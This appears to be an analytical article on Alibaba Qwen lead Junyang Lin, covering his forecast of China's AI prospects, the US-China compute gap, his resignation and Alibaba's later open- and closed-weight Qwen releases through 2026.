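ChinaTalk and Wallstreetcn worked from transcripts by different Chinese outlets, which is some reason to prefer plain 20%. But transcribers often tidy up speech, and Liu's quotation may be closer to what Lin said. Lin's original Chinese words would settle it. A video of the panel exists, but the machine-written summary in Video Highlight's *清华 AGI-Next 圆桌对话* leaves out the number. The difference in meaning is small, because someone who calls 20% very optimistic probably thinks the real chance is lower.

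More importantly, some reports also changed the event Lin was forecasting. Li asked about a Chinese company becoming the world leader by any route. Business Today described the forecast as being about overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic "through fundamental breakthroughs", and Wallstreetcn's summary, printed above its own transcript, described it as being about leading a new paradigm. A Chinese company could also become the leader by improving on known methods. Leading through a breakthrough can't be more likely than leading at all, so "less than 20%" might be a fair inference about breakthroughs, but Lin gave no separate number for them.

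eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* went further and attributed the estimate to researchers from Alibaba, Tencent and leading start-ups. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who had joined Tencent, in fact told the panel that the probability was "quite high". He argued that Chinese teams quickly reproduce whatever others have shown to be possible and often do it better, as they had with electric cars.

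Yao's optimism depended on China solving its problems with lithography and chip software, and on its AI companies finding business customers who would pay more, at home or abroad. He thought the most important shortage was of people willing to take big risks on unproven ideas. He had chosen OpenAI when asked earlier which company was most likely to lead the next major change in how AI is built. He and Lin described much the same obstacles but disagreed about how likely China was to overcome them.

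Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, gave no number. In his own talk, before the panel, he warned that the gap with the United States "might still be widening", despite the excitement about Chinese open models. He pointed out that most American models are closed, so success among open models is little evidence of how close Chinese models are to the best American ones. On the panel, he responded to Lin's complaint about delivery by suggesting that the government could help give people like Lin more time for innovation.

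Lin's forecast will be hard to score. The period he was asked about ends between January 2029 and January 2031, and neither he nor Li said what would make a company the leader. Different companies could lead in revenue, benchmark scores and original research. Even with an agreed measure, a Chinese company in first place wouldn't prove him wrong, since he gave that a 20% chance. He didn't seem very attached to the contest. When Li asked whether the widening compute gap frightened him, he said he cared more about whether a model was useful to society and could accept it not being the strongest.

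### Outside evidence on the gap

There is good evidence that Chinese developers have less computing power than American ones. The University of Washington's *The Mirror Scarcity* (2026) describes the United States as having plenty of chips and money but too little electricity, and China as having the opposite problem. Yao had said much the same about China's electricity and chips. According to Liu, American export controls kept Nvidia's two newest generations of processors, Blackwell and Rubin, out of China, along with the equipment needed to make similar chips.

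Chinese manufacturers could fill only part of the gap. Hugging Face noted that by October 2025 some developers were running models on processors from Huawei and Cambricon, and a few had begun training on Chinese chips. But these chips were hard to get in sufficient numbers. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) identified Huawei's bottleneck as high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that keep an AI processor supplied with data.

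The size of the gap is much less certain. King's College London's *Will China win the AI race?* gives the United States 39.7 million petaflops of AI compute in the summer of 2025 and China 400,000. (A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second.) The ratio is about 99 to 1, at the top of Lin's range. But China ranks seventh in the world in the same figures, with a third of India's capacity, which is hard to believe of a country with several leading AI developers. The count probably misses a lot of Chinese computing power.

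Lin could be right even if the figures greatly undercount China's computing power. If China had five times the recorded amount, the American lead would be about 20 to 1, still well within his range. China would need roughly ten times the recorded amount to bring the lead down to tenfold. Lin's claim is consistent with a wide range of true values because his highest estimate was ten times his lowest. If by "ours" he meant Alibaba's, national totals don't test the claim at all.

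His remark about American research spending has some later support. In August 2026 the Wallstreetcn reporter 许 summarised an interview with Dylan Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis and co-wrote the Huawei analysis, in *SemiAnalysis创始人：到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. Patel said that OpenAI and Anthropic were putting most of their new compute into developing their next models because they expected to earn more that way than by selling more use of their current ones. He described this as a recent shift away from serving customers, so it is weaker evidence of how the labs divided their compute when Lin spoke in January.

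The chip shortage could also ease. By early 2026 Washington had agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a processor two generations behind Rubin, and Liu cited a Reuters report that Beijing had conditionally approved purchases by Alibaba and three other companies. How much this would help Qwen's research depends on customer demand. In the hypothetical example, extra chips help research so much only because delivery stays the same. Lin told the panel, in Geopolitechs' translation, that the enormous use of AI for coding that American companies had described to him hadn't yet reached China. If it did, customers could use much of the new capacity.

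## How Western observers used the posts

Western observers used Lin's account in three main ways. Reporters took company news from it, developers and newsletter writers took technical news, and when he resigned, many people read his farewell as a sign of where Alibaba was heading. The account was a fairly good source of both kinds of news but a poor guide to strategy, because the farewell was seven words long and gave no reasons.

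### The robotics team

On 8 October 2025, Lin wrote on X that Alibaba had created a "small team for robotics and embodied AI" within Qwen. Embodied AI is AI that controls a physical machine. Bloomberg reported the news from his post the same day. Bloomberg Law's *Alibaba's Qwen Technology Lead Sets Up In-House Robot AI Team* (2025) took the post to mean that Alibaba was joining a global race to build physical products that use AI.

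Alibaba did join. *Junyang Lin*, a page in the computer-science bibliography dblp, lists a January 2026 paper Lin co-wrote on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. In June 2026 the company launched the Qwen Robot Suite, which Chen described in *Alibaba eyes physical world with its first suite of AI models* as three connected models. One helps a robot find its way, another predicts how a scene will change before the robot acts, and the third carries out the movement. Selected Alibaba Cloud customers were already testing them. Alibaba owns Chen's newspaper, the South China Morning Post, which disclosed this in the article.

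It's less clear that Lin's small team built these models. Alibaba credited Tongyi Lab, the larger research unit that included Qwen, and Lin had left three months earlier. LatePost, as translated by Geopolitechs, reported that another Tongyi team under Xu Zhuhong was doing similar work. The movement model is based on Qwen3.5-4B, but many Chinese robotics companies also build on Qwen's open models, so this doesn't show that Lin's team made it. Lin's post was accurate about his own team but didn't mention that Alibaba had a second one.

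### Technical news and promotion

Developers often used Lin's remarks to fill gaps in Alibaba's announcements. Willison quoted him to explain what Qwen3.5-Plus was, and Alibaba's documentation supported the explanation. Newsletters also passed on hints from Lin's colleagues. When Qwen abandoned hybrid thinking in July 2025, Lambert and Brand reported that members of the team had mentioned a new flagship thinking model and joked about coding models coming soon. Qwen began releasing separate thinking models before the end of the month.

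In the same newsletter, Nathan Lambert and Brand wrote that this friendliness had a commercial purpose. Chinese companies, they said, had been expanding on X since at least February because they wanted more American users for their models. Lambert leads post-training at the Allen Institute for AI, the American non-profit behind the OLMo models. Three leading Chinese labs had recently messaged him asking him to collaborate or promote their work, while no Western company had. Days before Moonshot AI launched Kimi K2, its account offered early access to people in the field, including some with small followings.

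Western companies had long given commentators early access, so the Chinese labs were adopting a normal marketing practice. Because China blocks X, the site is a natural place to reach foreign customers and researchers.

Lin's posts both informed readers and promoted Qwen. His explanation of Qwen3.5-Plus, for example, helped customers understand the product and helped Alibaba sell it. Promotion doesn't make the posts false, but Lin had much more reason to announce a new model's strengths than to mention a test on which a rival did better. Newsletter writers who relied on the labs for early news also had some reason to stay on good terms with them.

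### The resignation

By 4 a.m. in Beijing, less than four hours after Lin posted his farewell, it had more than 5,000 likes and 700 comments. Neither he nor Alibaba answered questions from the Reuters reporters Pan and Chen, so observers looked for his reasons for leaving mostly in Chinese reports that relied on unnamed sources.

Alibaba confirmed the departure the next day in a letter to staff, which Pan and Chen reported. The company set up a task force under chief executive Eddie Wu and two chief technology officers to speed up work on its main AI models, and promised more resources. One of those officers, Zhou Jingren of Alibaba Cloud, would continue to run Tongyi Lab. According to CnTechPost's *Alibaba CEO reaffirms open-source AI strategy after exec departures* (2026), Wu approved the resignation and promised to keep releasing open models. China Daily reported the same promise.

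There is good evidence that a reorganisation was under way. LatePost's unnamed sources described the plan to split up Qwen, and an AI-generated digest attached to Caixin's *Alibaba’s AI Model Chief Resigns* (2026) attributes a similar account to a company source. 36Kr reported what executives told staff at an emergency meeting on 4 March. Jiang Fang, Alibaba's chief talent officer, called the change an expansion and admitted, in Geopolitechs' translation, "We didn't communicate this organizational change well enough."

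It is less certain whether the reorganisation caused Lin to leave. Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?* (2026) listed several possible causes but cautioned that nobody had confirmed any of them. It also mentioned Lin's pessimistic forecast about China's chances in AI as a source of pressure on him, but said this probably had not led directly to his exit.

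One reported dispute was over what Lin's team should work on. Qwen had expanded into image generation, speech and robotics, where Tongyi Lab already had other teams. It had once proposed merging with Wanxiang, the lab's image and video team, and developed its own image model when the merger did not happen. Alibaba's new plan would instead have split Qwen's staff by function and merged each group with its counterpart elsewhere in the lab.

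The other dispute was over resources. At the meeting, staff asked why start-ups could easily buy computing power from Alibaba Cloud while Qwen's own researchers ran short. Zhou Jingren acknowledged that resources were tight and blamed "historical reasons" for the difference. This supports Lin's January remark that customers were taking most of the available compute. It also suggests that the shortage inside Qwen was partly Alibaba's choice, since the company was selling capacity that its researchers wanted.

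Some early explanations were wrong or incomplete. Willison thought Alibaba might have put a researcher from Google's Gemini team in charge of Qwen, but said he hadn't confirmed it. LatePost reported that the researcher, Zhou Hao, would take over post-training, while 36Kr reported that his exact role was still under discussion. Alibaba eventually put Dayiheng Liu, one of the staff who had questioned executives at the meeting, in charge of the language models.

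Posts on X also made the departures look more sudden than they were. *Qwen Core Team Resigns* (Zhang and Xing, 2026) listed Binyuan Hui among those who announced their exits after Lin, quoting Hui's post "bye qwen, me too." But Hui, who had led Qwen's coding models, had left in January and joined Meta. Yu Bowen, the head of post-training, left on the same day as Lin, and Kaixin Li, who had worked on Qwen3.5, also posted a farewell. 36Kr reported, without giving names, that many young researchers resigned that day too.

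The fall in Alibaba's share price is weak evidence of how much Lin mattered. The shares were down 4% that afternoon, but the Hong Kong market was down 2.8% because of fears about the war in Iran. A share that normally moves about 1.4 times as much as the market would have fallen roughly 4% without any news about the company.

### Testing the fears about open models

Willison hoped that Qwen3.5 wouldn't be the team's "swan song" and wrote that it would be a tragedy if the team broke up. Recode China AI didn't expect Alibaba to switch to closed models immediately, but predicted that the company would "almost certainly invest less in open-source efforts going forward."

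Lambert's concern was broader. In an interview after he visited Chinese labs in April 2026, he described open models as a protection against a few companies gaining too much power (Shao, *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs*). He had also expected the rising cost of training to widen the gap between open and closed models. He didn't think the departures from Qwen were quite like the internal politics he blamed for the failure of Meta's Llama 4.

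Qwen's releases since Lin left provide a test of these fears:

| Date in 2026 | Model | What Alibaba released |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Qwen3.6-Plus | Hosted service only |
| 16 and 22 April | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Qwen3.6-27B | Downloadable weights |
| May | Qwen3.7-Max | Hosted service only |
| 12 August | Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, the basis of Qwen3.8-Max | Downloadable weights for text only, under a custom licence |
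| 14 August | Qwen3.8-27B | Downloadable weights under Apache 2.0 |
| August | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Downloadable weights under the Qwen Community License |
| 16 November | Qwen4-Max | Hosted service only |
| 4 December | Qwen4-35B-A3B | Downloadable weights under Apache 2.0 |

Qwen continued to release strong models after Qwen3.5. By August, Willison was calling Qwen3.8-27B "a truly astonishing model" in a post collected in *64 posts tagged “qwen”* (Willison, 2026). It scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, one point behind GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with 753 billion parameters, almost 28 times as many as Qwen3.8-27B. Lin's team may deserve some of the credit, because Qwen built the 3.8 models on the architecture of Qwen3.5.

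The pace of open releases doesn't seem to have fallen much either. Alibaba had released more than 400 open models by early March, or about 13 a month since August 2023. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026) puts the total at more than 460 by mid-August, or about 11 a month since early March. Both totals are rounded, so the difference may mean nothing. Recode's forecast was about Alibaba's spending, which these totals don't measure.

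In the spring, Recode's pessimism seemed justified. CnTechPost's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.6-Plus, targeting agentic coding* (2026) described the model as one of several closed releases from a company seeking more profit from AI. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, referred to a continuing "shift from open to closed models". But Alibaba had also kept its Max models closed while Lin was in charge.

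In August, Alibaba released the weights of a Max model, which it hadn't done under Lin. According to Qwen's model card, the open version accepts only text and always reasons before answering. The hosted version can also read images and answer without reasoning first. It handles a million tokens by default, compared with 262,144 for the open version, which users can extend.

Its licence was also less generous than Apache 2.0. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* explained that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must credit the model. Companies that sell access to the model or build a coding or office assistant on it need a separate licence if their annual revenue exceeds $50 million. At two bytes per parameter, the weights would take about 4.8 terabytes, so most people would have to use the model through a hosting company. Alibaba had therefore restricted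 the businesses best placed to make the model widely available, which also compete with Alibaba Cloud.

The licence for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is stricter still. Any company that sells access to language models, whatever its revenue, must get Qwen's permission before using the model commercially. Researchers can download it, and companies can use it internally. Users asked on the model's page why it didn't have an Apache licence. These terms fit LatePost's report that some people at Alibaba worried about free models reducing sales of paid access.

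In November Alibaba again released its flagship model without open weights. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reported that the model has 2.4 trillion parameters and that developers must pay to use it. Alibaba promised to release smaller open versions soon, according to Сизов (2026), in *Alibaba представляє нову флагманську модель штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian version of a Bloomberg report. The first arrived 18 days later. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) confirmed that it had downloadable weights and an Apache 2.0 licence.

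Recode was right that Alibaba wouldn't abandon open models at once. Its forecast of lower investment remains unproven, although the new licences for two of the larger models are more restrictive. Alibaba's policy after Lin looks much like its policy under him. Small models are open and the largest are usually closed, with Qwen3.8-Max the main exception.

Pressure from other companies may explain that exception better than anything inside Qwen. Recode had suggested that DeepSeek's open models would push rivals to stay open. In July 2026 Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an even larger open model, and Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max within days. The same week, China's leader, Xi Jinping, gave a speech encouraging open source. Willison relayed the analyst Ben Thompson's theory that the speech had influenced Alibaba. The Kimi K3 announcement and the speech came too close together for their timing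 to show which mattered more.

### Other sources on Chinese labs

Technical reports are better than Lin's short posts for learning how a model works, but companies choose whether to publish them. When Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max, it hadn't published a technical report or disclosed the training data.

Chinese business reporting was much more useful for understanding the resignation. LatePost and 36Kr had sources who could describe the disputed teams and the staff meeting. Those sources may have had grievances, and readers can't judge the sources without knowing who they were. But the reports included executives' answers as well as employees' complaints, and Alibaba's staff letter confirmed some of the main facts.

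Lin had more room to explain himself, particularly about computing power, in his talks than in his short posts on X. But the talks were translated, while he wrote the posts in English himself.

Lambert visited several labs, so he could compare them, but the labs managed the visits carefully. He told Shao that the labs "want to look good to Western audiences" and that two to four communications or operations staff usually sat in on meetings, with three to five at Alibaba. In April, the visitors were surprised by how little training data the labs seemed to buy from outside, but by July they were hearing that Chinese labs wanted to buy it. Lambert and Brand discussed this on the podcast, in *Open models recap*, and considered putting "error bars" on what the labs had told them.

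The visits also showed why Lin can't represent Chinese AI as a whole. Observers quoted him partly because he wrote in English, posted often and worked for a company that wanted foreign developers. Lambert thought small open models were especially valuable to Alibaba because they brought developers to its cloud business, while he saw Moonshot as more focused on building the most capable model it could. Researchers at other labs told Lambert that they had tested DeepSeek's technical ideas and found that some didn't improve their own models.

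Lin's posts described one company's products, so they were not a guide to other Chinese companies' licences or to government policy. While he was announcing models under Apache 2.0 in 2025, Tencent released one whose licence prohibited its use in the European Union, Britain and South Korea.

Following more Chinese researchers on X would only partly solve this problem, because the labs that most want Western attention would still be the easiest to hear from. Lambert's group got to visit every lab it wanted to except DeepSeek, and he told Shao that he had "no idea what DeepSeek is doing."
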